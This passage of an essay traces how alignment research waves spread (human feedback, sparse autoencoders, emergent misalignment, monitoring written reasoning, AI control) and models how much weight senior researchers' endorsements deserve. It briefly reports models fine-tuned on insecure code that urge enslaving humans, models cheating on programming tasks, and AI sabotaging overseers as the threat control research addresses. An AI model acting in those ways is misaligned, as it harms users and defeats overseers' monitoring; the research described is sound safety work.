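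Another reader thought that accepting an argument could also be a form of deference. Someone who hears technical reasons for short timelines may believe she is weighing evidence when she has heard only the reasons that a person with that conclusion chose to pass on. She would also need to hear the counterarguments, which she might not know exist.

Clarke proposed that people name their sources whenever they give a forecast, for instance by admitting that they simply trust Cotra. *Broad Timelines*, another forum post, instead gives probabilities close to what its writer would believe without deferring to others, in order to avoid "deference cascades". The writer admits that views formed with and without deference are hard to separate, because even the latter came from conversations with many people.

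## Who started the main waves of alignment research?

Researchers who take their forecasts from a few prominent people may still choose their topics for other reasons, so the histories of particular waves of research are better evidence of who decides what the field works on. Four waves are well documented: training models on human feedback, splitting a network's activity into readable features, the discovery of emergent misalignment, and monitoring what models write while they reason.

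*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, gives a rough idea of how large such topics are. It sorts about 800 links, mostly from the year to November 2025, into some 70 research agendas, and for many agendas it estimates how many people worked on them full-time. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. According to their *Methodology*, one paper can appear under several agendas, and the review mostly covers work on problems that were already clear enough to write papers about. The counts can separate a large topic from a small one, but a difference of two or three papers means nothing. They are also a poor guide to growth, because the 2024 review had only about 300 links and the compilers searched harder the following year. The compilers put the field's growth at around 20% a year.

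### Human feedback and scalable oversight

To train a model on human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of the model's outputs and asks which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer rewards the first model for outputs that the second one scores highly.

Researchers were training AI on human feedback before 2016. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained software agents on people's live ratings by 2009, and within a few years Riad Akrour and colleagues were training agents on comparisons between behaviours. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors, including Christiano, published a list of concrete safety problems. One was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when people can't check everything it does. A year later Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip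 from about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Three proposals for supervising more capable systems followed in 2018. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person solves a hard task with help from copies of an AI, and the AI then learns to imitate the result. In Geoffrey Irving's debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In Leike's recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next system.

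*What just happened?*, a forum post by Richard Ngo (2026), gives the fullest history of what came next. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, is critical of almost everyone involved, including himself. He considers Christiano's public writing the main set of arguments that changed the alignment community's mind. Christiano had argued that very capable AI might come from existing methods, so researchers could start aligning it without a deeper theory of intelligence.

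Ngo's focus on Christiano partly reflects who wrote things down, since historians who work from documents tend to credit the people who wrote them with starting things. Ngo believes that Carl Shulman, another researcher, had some similar ideas, and that neither Shulman nor Amodei published much about their views at the time. He also says that many other people influenced events in ways that are harder to trace.

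The method then spread as its developers changed jobs, so the same small group was involved in early chatbots at three competing companies. At OpenAI, the method led to InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT in 2022. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, whose first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

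Seniority alone doesn't explain this, because Hassabis, the most senior person at DeepMind, was a sceptic. He later said he had thought Sparrow wouldn't work, since using reinforcement learning this way "seemed too easy". Ngo also recalls a talk Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019, which argued that AI as capable as people might be only about six years away. Hardly anyone at the company except Shane Legg, one of its founders, was sympathetic. Irving had more success after he arrived. Sebastian Mallaby, whose history of DeepMind Ngo quotes, writes that Irving "tipped the balance" towards large language models.

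Leike and Irving, both safety researchers, thought that existing methods would achieve a lot. But Irving had seen OpenAI's research from the inside and knew, though he could not say so explicitly, that it had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, its best-known model at the time. His colleagues could reasonably assume that he was better informed, which would make him a fashion leader in the cascade model's sense. The comparison is rough, because they recommended slightly different things and language models improved quickly in the meantime.

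Companies that wanted to sell chatbots had their own reasons to adopt human feedback. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, pointed out in a reply to Ngo that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and another commenter added that a company can't sell a model it can't align.

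Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, in which case human feedback contributed less to the boom than its history suggests. Ngo considers this implausible because the people judging InstructGPT preferred a small model trained with human feedback to the much larger GPT-3, though Beth Barnes, another researcher, thinks the small model had probably learned the tastes of those particular judges. If Ngo is right, any company that tried human feedback would have kept it. On either view, opinion leaders had little influence after 2022.

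They may have mattered more before then. Marks wrote that as he read about Christiano's choices, he kept thinking that he would have done the same. This could mean that someone else in Christiano's position at OpenAI would have taken the same steps. But Marks also says that he follows a policy similar to Christiano's and Leike's, so they may have influenced his view. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Christiano about much else, praised one of the follow-up papers for measuring when the method breaks down. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

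Comparing the two halves of the leaders' programme gives the best evidence on how much their status mattered. The same people promoted human feedback and scalable oversight in the same years, so their status was the same for both. Human feedback became standard, and in 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that all the laboratories were using it or a variant. The 2025 review calls the work that grew out of human feedback iterative alignment, and describes it as "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

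Scalable oversight remained much smaller. Anthropic has a team for it, and Transformer's news article *No, alignment isn't solved* lists it among current approaches, but the review found only six papers on debate in a year. Christiano and the others had justified human feedback as a first step towards something better, but Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at more principled work at OpenAI, and neither got far. Human feedback came with a recipe that worked on the models companies already had, whereas the 2018 proposals mostly concerned systems that did not exist yet.

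It is hard to establish how quickly people joined each wave. Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment articles rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, but that count covers the whole field, not individual waves. Some of the growth may also be writing that would have stayed in emails and private documents before the Alignment Forum opened in 2018.

### Sparse autoencoders and a test of Merton's claim

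A neural network often uses the same neuron for several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to understand. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this by finding features that each have one meaning. Neuroscientists had used a similar idea, sparse coding, since the 1990s. In September 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Chris Olah, the best-known interpretability researcher, published a study of how networks pack many features into few neurons. The team suggested searching for these single-meaning features as one possible solution.

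Other researchers tried sparse autoencoders before Anthropic published its own results. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, a small London company, posted an interim report on using them to recover features in toy data. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who were not at a large laboratory, replicated its results the next summer. In September 2023 Cunningham, Riggs, Sharkey and two others released a paper that applied the method to small public language models. Anthropic's paper, with about two dozen authors, came out less than three weeks later and used the company's own tiny model.

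These two papers come close to the test that Merton wanted, in which a famous and an obscure author make the same discovery. If he was right, we would expect Anthropic's paper to have received much more credit than the other.

Formal credit seems fairly even. Later papers commonly cite both when they introduce the method, and Cunningham's paper was accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, while Anthropic published only on its own website. But the public heard mostly about Anthropic. In May 2024 the company applied the method to one of its commercial models and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned this feature up, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation, and newspapers covered the research widely. Cunningham had joined Anthropic by then and co-wrote the paper on this work. It is the method's best-known paper, so people who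 trace the method back through it will find his name, but as an Anthropic employee.

The two papers differ in other ways that could affect their reception. Anthropic's was longer and let readers browse the features in an interactive display. Cunningham's used public models, which other people could work on immediately. The groups were also not independent, since Sharkey's report built on Anthropic's 2022 study. A better test would look at who cited each paper in the first months and whether they had any connection to either team.

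Even so, the pattern agrees with the studies of standards engineers and Hughes investigators, in which a name counted for less when readers could judge the work in other ways. Researchers could run the method themselves, so they had little reason to rely on Anthropic's name, whereas newspaper readers had little else to go on. Merton's idea of a focalizing function fits this case better than his claim about credit, because Olah's team had turned a scattered difficulty into a problem that outsiders could work on, and some of them solved part of it before the team did.

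OpenAI published its own large sparse autoencoders in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a set called Gemma Scope that summer. Later tests of the method were less impressive than the demonstrations. In January 2025 a Stanford group found that simple methods steered a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. In February a study that Neel Nanda co-wrote reached a similar conclusion about detecting what a model represents.

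Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind then tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple classifier that read the network's raw activity did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, especially on messages unlike the training data. In March 2025 the team published these results and said it would give lower priority to fundamental research on the method.

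Few people seem to have left sparse coding as soon as Nanda's team did, which suggests that most weren't following the team. The review lists 44 papers on sparse coding in the year to November 2025, more than on any other interpretability agenda, and estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on it. Four of the twelve months came before the announcement, and some later papers must have been nearly finished when it came out, so the figures can't rule out a slow decline. But the largest groups kept using closely related tools. The day after the announcement, Anthropic published a method for tracing a model's reasoning that relies on a variant of the autoencoder. In June, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to explain emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind itself released an expanded Gemma Scope in December.

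A student with a project on Gemma Scope also had a reason to carry on, because the method might be useful for exploring a model even if it was a poor detector. As in the threshold models, the wave could continue without one of its leaders.

Some people may have had doubts long before the announcement. Marks wrote in 2026 that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy, with shoddy work and illusory progress. Ngo praises Olah's earlier research but not the work on sparse autoencoders. If many researchers published on sparse autoencoders while privately doubting them, the wave was partly a reputational bandwagon of the kind Scharfstein and Stein described.

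Nanda's team has since promoted a different approach, which Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes as using simple tools on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. The review names Nanda and nine others and estimates that 30 to 60 people work this way, but it lists only three papers. If the number of papers grows quickly, it will be worth checking whether the new authors had been following Nanda or had come to doubt autoencoders for their own reasons.

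### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six co-authors reported that they had trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

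Nobody had published an agenda calling for this research. The researchers noticed the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publication, the group asked other researchers to predict the outcome, and they found the result highly unexpected. This makes it hard to argue that the field was already moving towards the topic.

The field was also ready in that researchers were already building model organisms, which are models given a deliberate fault so that it can be studied. Transformer quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that these provide "a testing ground for iteration". Betley and colleagues had found one that almost anyone could make, because they released their data and code, and anyone could pay OpenAI to train a copy of the model on the data.

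By June 2025 a team that included Nanda had produced the effect more reliably, in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and OpenAI had traced it to particular features inside its own model. The review counts 17 papers on the topic and estimates that 10 to 50 people were working on it. The original paper came out nine months before the count ended, so this is fast growth for a topic that nobody had expected.

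Evans had some status of his own. In 2021 he helped create TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and many people in the field followed his work. Ngo singles it out for praise as an attempt to understand surprising phenomena. If an unknown student had posted the same result, it might have taken weeks longer to spread, and some readers might have assumed it was a mistake. But once other groups reproduced the effect, readers no longer had to trust the people who first reported it.

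The topic was still growing in 2026. Gleave, in *AI in 2025*, listed emergent misalignment among the harms that became more visible that year. Anthropic found that a model can also become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks, so the effect doesn't require deliberately bad training data. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026.

### Forty authors on written reasoning

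Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 about 40 researchers published a position paper asking developers to study this kind of monitoring and keep it possible. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the AI Security Institute, universities and several non-profits. They included Shane Legg and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the paper. Its two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were much less famous.

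This list of names had enough status to start a wave, if status alone can do that, but researchers were already working on the topic. OpenAI released a model that reasons at length in September 2024, and in March 2025 its researchers showed that a second model could catch misbehaviour by reading the first one's reasoning. The review counts 17 papers on such monitoring over one year, but more than seven months of that year came before the position paper, and the review doesn't give the number published after it. A report on the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* lists the subject among the talks and describes it as a temporary opportunity, which is similar to the position paper's message.

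The names on the paper probably mattered more to companies than to researchers choosing a topic. A doctoral student can study written reasoning without anyone's permission, but only the companies can decide not to train their models in ways that make the reasoning useless for monitoring. Staff who argue against such training can cite a paper signed by their own senior colleagues, and this influence would not show up in a count of papers.

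An earlier episode suggests that individuals can do little to hold back an idea that other people are ready to discover. Getting a model to reason in writing began as a trick that users discovered by experimenting. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew about it more than a year before it became common and didn't publicise it widely, apparently for fear of speeding up AI progress. Other people found it anyway. Leo Gao, now at OpenAI, says he also pushed hard for the research group EleutherAI not to promote the trick, but he is no longer sure this made any difference.

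### Copying Redwood

Participants in the discussion of Ngo's post also described a fifth wave, and theirs is the most direct account of people copying a leader. In December 2023 Redwood Research, a small non-profit, published the first paper on AI control, which means arranging safeguards so that an AI can do useful work even if it is trying to sabotage its overseers. The review lists 22 papers on control in a year and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute among the organisations involved, although it estimates that only 5 to 50 people were working on it.

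One commenter said that Redwood had chosen control for reasons specific to its position and the strategic situation, and that many junior researchers took up the topic without understanding those reasons. The commenter thought many of them had wasted their time. Small grants and training programmes, the commenter said, expected people to start building something by their third day, when it might have been better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and two more writing proposals that laboratories could use. The commenter suspected that mentors would have welcomed such a plan but that the juniors were afraid to suggest it.

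In this account, the leaders aren't trying to lead. People want someone to tell them what to do, and when nobody does, they copy what the highest-status researchers are doing. Those researchers may have a good reason for their choice that depends on a contact or skill their followers lack.

The commenter gave no numbers, and the large laboratories may have taken up control because they needed it. But the account can be tested. The same commenter said that by 2026 Redwood was focusing more on other problems, such as helping models do better conceptual work, and had explained its reasons less fully than it had for control. If junior researchers now move to these problems without a new result to draw them, they are probably following Redwood.

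### Topics that leaders backed and few took up

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get a model to report the information it has, even when something has tampered with the cameras and other sensors people rely on. Early in 2022 the centre offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

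This was a lot of attention for a new problem in a small field, but people who enter a contest don't necessarily change their research topic. Nearly four years later, the review counted nine papers under the heading of extracting latent knowledge and estimated that 20 to 40 people worked on it. These papers are mostly about finding beliefs or hidden goals in the internal activity of existing models, which is easier than the worst-case problem in the report. The centre itself moved on to theoretical work on heuristic explanations, which had five papers and at most ten people.

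Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation in the field, offered an explanation for such cases in February 2023. In "AI alignment researchers don't seem to stack", he argued that hiring four times as many good researchers doesn't make the work go four times as fast. He wrote that the people with promising approaches each have their own vision and have rarely found others who can carry it forward.

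If he is right, part of a leader's approach is an intuition that she can't pass on. Fujimura's cancer researchers, by contrast, could pass on a standard method without passing on anyone's intuition. However, Soares was describing his impressions, and MIRI's secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to join in. Ngo notes that MIRI had decided to keep its research private by default, in case the research helped other people to build more capable AI.

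The review shows how many agendas with a prominent backer remained small. The table sets some of them beside the waves described above.

| Agenda | Prominent person or group behind it | Papers in the year to November 2025 | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Olah's team at Anthropic | 44 | 50–100 |
| AI control | Redwood Research | 22 | 5–50 |
| Emergent misalignment | Evans | 17 | 10–50 |
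| Monitoring written reasoning | Signatories of the position paper | 17 | 10–100 |
| Natural abstractions | John Wentworth | 10 | 1–10 |
| Debate | Irving | 6 | not estimated |
| Assistance games | Stuart Russell | 5 | not estimated |
| Heuristic explanations | Christiano's centre | 5 | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | Bengio | 2 | 1–10 |

Russell and Bengio are more eminent than anyone who started the larger waves. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In 2016 he and his colleagues at Berkeley proposed assistance games, in which a machine is uncertain about what people want and learns it by watching them. Christiano and Leike taught their robot to do a backflip a year later, so the two approaches competed for attention, and the less eminent group's approach attracted more of it. Bengio's plan for an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own dates only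 from 2025, so it may still grow.

### Wentworth's explanation

Wentworth works on natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to share the same concepts. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he argues that such agendas stay small because tractable problems have attracted the most attention, whether or not they matter. He compares researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

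Wentworth imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. One chooses eliciting latent knowledge, understands how hard it is, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. The other chooses debate, produces some small results and keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Debate can end up with more researchers this way even if nobody believes it is more important. Wentworth adds that many people also flinch from a hard problem as soon as they see no way to begin, and then find reasons to work on something easier.

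The review counts more papers on latent knowledge than on debate, so its figures don't support his choice of example. They do support his general point, because research on latent knowledge grew mainly in a form that lets people run experiments on existing models. Christiano's support was enough to get many people to try the original problem, but the quick results came from this easier version.

Wentworth also tells a story in which the head of an AI laboratory consults two safety thinkers, named Eliezer and Paul. One says that alignment is very hard and incompatible with a race to build advanced AI. The other holds views that, interpreted loosely, might permit a race. The head adopts the second thinker's view as the company's official safety model, in a version even more favorable to racing than the original. In this story the company makes the thinker prominent because he is useful to it,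 not because he persuaded it.

Ngo's history describes a similar case. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed OpenAI's strategy of scaling up its language models, but that people outside the company took Christiano's reputation as evidence that it was on the right path. If so, they were following an opinion that Christiano did not hold.

LessWrong users disagreed about the post when they reviewed it about a year later. One voted against it, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems that people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of fellows on the MATS programme. Another found the account of flinching insightful but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem. Wentworth referred readers to earlier posts for the argument that the popular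 topics are unimportant, and did not try to prove it in this one. His account of how topics compete could be right even if he is wrong about which ones matter.

### Why successes are misleading

Human feedback, sparse autoencoders and control each had a prominent person or group at or near the beginning, so three of the five waves appear to have had a leader. The five agendas in the lower part of the table also had leaders, as did eliciting latent knowledge, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. If these eight count as failures, leaders succeeded in three of eleven attempts. The true rate is probably lower, because the list includes only failures that people still remember.

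Leaders also make more attempts. In the group of articles that Kirchner and colleagues labelled alignment foundations, the five most prolific authors had 444 articles between them out of 988, though joint articles are counted more than once. If ten people in a field of a thousand made 30% of its proposals, and every proposal had the same chance of starting a wave, those ten would start about 30% of the waves without any special influence. A historian who saw 1% of the field start nearly a third of its waves might still conclude that they were very powerful.

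Comparing their success rate with that of unknown researchers would help, but hardly anyone records unknown researchers' failures. A proposal that nobody takes up leaves little more than a forum post, and some ideas are never published. Jan Kulveit, who runs a research group in Prague, wrote in reply to Ngo that in early 2023 his group had discussed several ways to make language models more capable and had deliberately published none of them. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. His group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and he thought it might have become bigger and more famous if it had pursued those ideas.

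### How many waves needed a leader

Here a wave "needed" a high-status starter if it would probably have started much later or stayed much smaller without someone who already had standing in the field.

| Wave | What existed before | Who made it visible | Evidence that came with it | Standing in 2026 | Needed a high-status starter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, from 2017 | Earlier work on learning from human ratings | Christiano, Amodei, Leike and Irving | A working method, later a better product | Standard in industry; scalable oversight still small | Probably, for its timing |
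| Sparse autoencoders, from 2023 | Sparse coding; Anthropic's 2022 study | Cunningham and co-authors, then Anthropic | Readable features at first; weak results on practical tasks from 2025 | Tools still in use, with more doubt about their value | Not to start, but probably to grow so large |
| Emergent misalignment, from 2025 | Deliberately faulty models | Betley, Evans and co-authors | A surprising result that others quickly reproduced | Active | No |
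| Monitoring written reasoning, from 2025 | Reasoning models; OpenAI's experiments | About 40 authors from competing organisations | Experiments from several laboratories | Active | No, except to influence companies |
| AI control, from 2023 | Little work under that name | Redwood Research | An argument and early experiments | Active, though Redwood is shifting its focus | Probably |

On this reading, two of the five waves, human feedback and control, probably needed a high-status starter. One would have been smaller without a famous laboratory, and two would have happened anyway. The conclusion about human feedback depends on Ngo's account and on the assumption that companies would have taken several years longer to see the method's value by themselves. The conclusion about control rests largely on one commenter's impression and is the easiest to overturn. Even in these two cases, the starters'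 advantage may not have been status. Christiano was a doctoral student when he began the work on human feedback, and was well known on LessWrong but not in machine learning. He and his colleagues were working at the right companies at the right time, and some of their current status came from the wave itself.

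## Does a senior researcher's choice carry more information than it appears to?

The alignment waves suggest that a leader's backing is seldom enough to make a topic grow. The more practical question for a researcher choosing what to work on is how much to change her own opinion of AI control when someone senior takes it up, or of sparse autoencoders when someone senior drops them.

### How much an accurate opinion counts for

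Suppose several people judge independently which of two options is better, and both options are equally likely at the start. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how to combine such judgements in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same rule with examples. The group is right most often if each vote counts in proportion to

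log(q / (1 − q))

where q is that person's accuracy. These are the log-odds of the cascade models, so the rule simply adds up independent evidence.

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first person therefore counts as much as about 5.4 people like the second. If five of them disagree with her, the group should still side with her, but if six do, it should side with them.

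| Leader's accuracy | Number of people right 60% of the time she counts for | Number of people right 55% of the time she counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 10.9 |

Less accurate people can still improve a group's decisions. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. If one of the best two decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. An equal vote lowers this to 87.7%, but the weighted vote raises it to 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the group follows the best two when they agree and lets the other three decide when they don't.

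In another example, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the group does best to follow the most accurate one. If the least accurate person improves to 65%, an equal vote becomes best. The most accurate person's weight is unchanged, because it depends only on her own accuracy, but the other two can now outvote her.

Using the rule requires knowing how accurate each person is. Shapley and Grofman suggest looking at past predictions or, if there are none, asking experts to rate one another. Status is an informal version of such ratings. But people who rate a famous researcher have usually read her work knowing it was hers, so their ratings may include some of the extra credit Merton described.

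A reader who is unsure how accurate a leader is should give her less weight. If her accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, she is right 75% of the time on average and should count for 2.7 ordinary people, half as many as if her accuracy were known to be 90%. A reader who gives her the weight due to 90% accuracy lets her overrule five colleagues. If she is no more accurate than they are, that reader will be right 60% of the time, instead of the 68% they would get by following the colleagues' majority.

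### What a leader may know

A leader may be more accurate about a topic than her publications suggest. She may have run pilot experiments she never wrote up, or heard privately that a rival's method works. Suppose she has three independent pieces of evidence, each right 70% of the time, and chooses what most of them support. Her choice is then right 78% of the time and has a weight of 1.29. An outsider who assumes she has only one such piece will give her choice a weight of 0.85.

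Failed attempts are especially hard for outsiders to learn about. If a senior researcher has tried four approaches to a problem and is now working on a fifth, her choice reflects four results that perhaps nobody else has seen. Sometimes outsiders know that such information exists, as when Irving recommended language models to DeepMind colleagues who knew he had come from OpenAI. Usually they don't, and have to guess how sure she is from what she gave up to make the choice.

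### Costly choices and free endorsements

Ann has an established research agenda and is considering a new topic. She gains G by switching if the topic is good, and loses L if it is bad, because she will have given up grants and expertise for nothing. If c is her confidence that the topic is good, switching pays when

cG > (1 − c)L, or c > L / (G + L)

If a senior researcher would lose four times as much from a failed switch to a new topic as she would gain from a successful one, she will switch only if she is more than 80% confident that it will succeed. Anyone who knows this can infer from her switch that she is at least 80% confident. If she only praises the topic, which carries no risk for her, they can infer only that she is more than 50% confident.

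These are minimum figures. Suppose that, as far as an observer knows, Ann's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and that topics she rates at 70% turn out to be good 70% of the time. A topic she switches to is then 90% likely to be good, and one she endorses without having to switch is 75% likely to be good. If she endorses a topic but stays with her old one when she could have switched, her confidence is between 50% and 80%, or 65% on average. That endorsement has a weight of 0.62, while a switch has a weight of 2.20. So when a leader praises a topic, checking whether she works on it is useful.

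Observers can overestimate how much a researcher gave up by switching topics. If a funder gives Ann a reward B for switching, whether or not the topic succeeds, her threshold falls to (L − B) / (G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, a reward of 1 lowers it from 80% to 60%, and a reward of 2 lowers it to 40%, so she may switch to a topic that she expects to fail. When a funder offers a lot of money for work on a topic, a switch to it is therefore weak evidence that the topic is good. A new doctoral student's choice of topic is also weak evidence, because the student has little to give up.

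Ann's confidence also reflects the published evidence. If that evidence alone made the topic 60% likely to be good, a switch that reveals 80% confidence adds only 0.98 to the log-odds (1.39 minus 0.41). A reader who has read the same papers and adds the full 1.39 counts that evidence twice.

She may also be overconfident. If topics she rates at 80% turn out to be good only 65% of the time, a switch she makes at 80% confidence has a weight of 0.62. An observer can infer her confidence from how much she gives up to switch, but needs her track record to judge how far to trust it.

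### Does a good record justify extra trust?

Merton thought it unfair that eminent scientists get more credit for the same achievement. Strevens (2006), in *The Role of the Matthew Effect in Science*, argues that the extra credit is fair, and that one can still explain why scientists, including those who benefit, think otherwise. As Heesen (2017) summarises the idea in *Academic superstars*, a well-known name makes a paper more trustworthy, and the famous scientist earns the extra recognition by adding this trust. Strevens thinks it obvious that a discovery has "more initial credibility" if it comes from someone with a record of success.

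To illustrate the log-odds rule, suppose two scientists report the same finding, which was beforehand equally likely to be true or false. The first scientist is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. With only the first scientist's report, a reader can be 90% confident in the finding and start building on it. With only the second's, the reader would be 60% confident and might wait for someone to repeat the work. The first report is more useful to the reader, even though both describe the same finding.

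This argument works only if past success predicts future reliability. Heesen objects that past success may be luck. In one of his models, every scientist runs the same number of experiments, and only those whose experiments all succeed become stars. Suppose that each scientist runs ten experiments, and that 5% of scientists are good and the rest are average. Good scientists' experiments succeed 90% of the time, and average scientists' succeed 80% of the time. A good scientist then becomes a star 35% of the time and an average one 11% of the time. But average scientists are so much more common that only 15% of the stars are good. Heesen proves that this share can be arbitrarily small if good scientists are rare enough.

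The example weakens Strevens's premise but doesn't refute it. A star is still about three times as likely to be good as a randomly chosen scientist, so her record deserves some weight. Heesen accepts that people may be right to trust a star more, and argues only that her record isn't conclusive.

He also shows that small differences in quality can lead to large differences in attention. In his main model, academics prefer papers that contain more information, such as more repetitions of an experiment. Under certain conditions, if a paper reports two kinds of experiment, each extra repetition of both at least doubles its average readership. A paper with five repetitions of each then has, on average, at least 16 times as many readers as a paper with one of each. So we can't compare citations to work out how many ordinary researchers a leader should count for.

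Scientists may also credit the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that usually no central body awards prestige for a discovery. Each scientist credits whoever she associates with it, and prestige is the sum of these decisions. In their model, well-connected scientists can therefore accumulate prestige without being more skilled.

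One of Rubin and Schneider's historical examples is a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which social scientists usually call the Schelling model after the economist Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had begun a more general version in a dissertation twenty years earlier, and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling. Schelling then wrote a widely accessible book about his ideas, which seems to have helped him get the credit. Rubin and Schneider are criticising an earlier paper by Strevens about the rule that credit goes to whoever is first, but their point also matters here because people often judge a scientist's record by what others credit her with.

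On Strevens's argument, a laureate who adds his name to a student's paper earns some credit for the trust his name brings. This seems reasonable if he checked the work, but if he only added his name, readers trust the paper more than they should.

Heesen goes further and claims that nobody can find out whether most stars are competent or lucky. Finding out would require comparing the next papers by stars and by unknown scientists, and the only people who can judge those papers favour famous names. This seems too pessimistic. Experimenters can hide the names, as Huber and colleagues did. Some predictions have outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the author, such as which of two methods will score higher on a test.

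### When ten endorsements are worth two

If several leaders endorse the same topic, their opinions add up only if they reached them separately. Leaders often talk to one another, read the same drafts and have the same former supervisors. When the errors of any two people correlate at ρ, the average of n equally good opinions is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten endorsers whose errors correlate at 0.5 therefore amount to 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

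| Number of endorsers | Errors correlate at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If endorsers' errors have correlation ρ, their endorsements carry at most as much information as 1/ρ independent opinions, however many people endorse the topic. At a correlation of 0.5, adding 990 names to a list of ten contributes less than adding one independent opinion. Followers who joined only because of a leader add no information, as in the cascade models.

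It is hard to measure how strongly two people's errors correlate, but often easy to see how regularly they agree. Suppose each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, they will agree on 52% of questions and be right in 69% of those cases. If they agree on 90% of questions, they are right in only 61% of the cases where they agree, hardly more often than either of them alone. If they agree on only 40%, they are right in 75% of those cases. An endorsement by two researchers who usually disagree is therefore better evidence than one by two who usually agree.

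Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing people into blocs whose members influence one another but not people in other blocs, then treating each bloc as a single voter weighted by its accuracy as a group. If thirty employees of one laboratory endorse a method because of the same internal experiment, and three people elsewhere have tested it and disagree, counting names would favour the method by ten to one, while counting blocs would give one vote for it and up to three against.

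A public list also leaves out people who were asked to sign and declined. Ten signatures are stronger evidence if the organisers approached twelve people than if they approached fifty. Some people decline because they are busy or dislike public letters, so a refusal is weaker evidence than a signature, but thirty or forty refusals could easily outweigh ten signatures.

### Recommending one's own topic

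Leaders often endorse programmes they started. Suppose Ann would recommend her own agenda 95% of the time if it were good and 80% of the time if it were bad. Her recommendation then has a weight of ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, the same as the opinion of someone who is right 54% of the time. If she gives the agenda up, the weight against it is ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, as if someone who is right 80% of the time had rejected it. Outsiders therefore learn much more when she abandons her agenda than when she recommends it.

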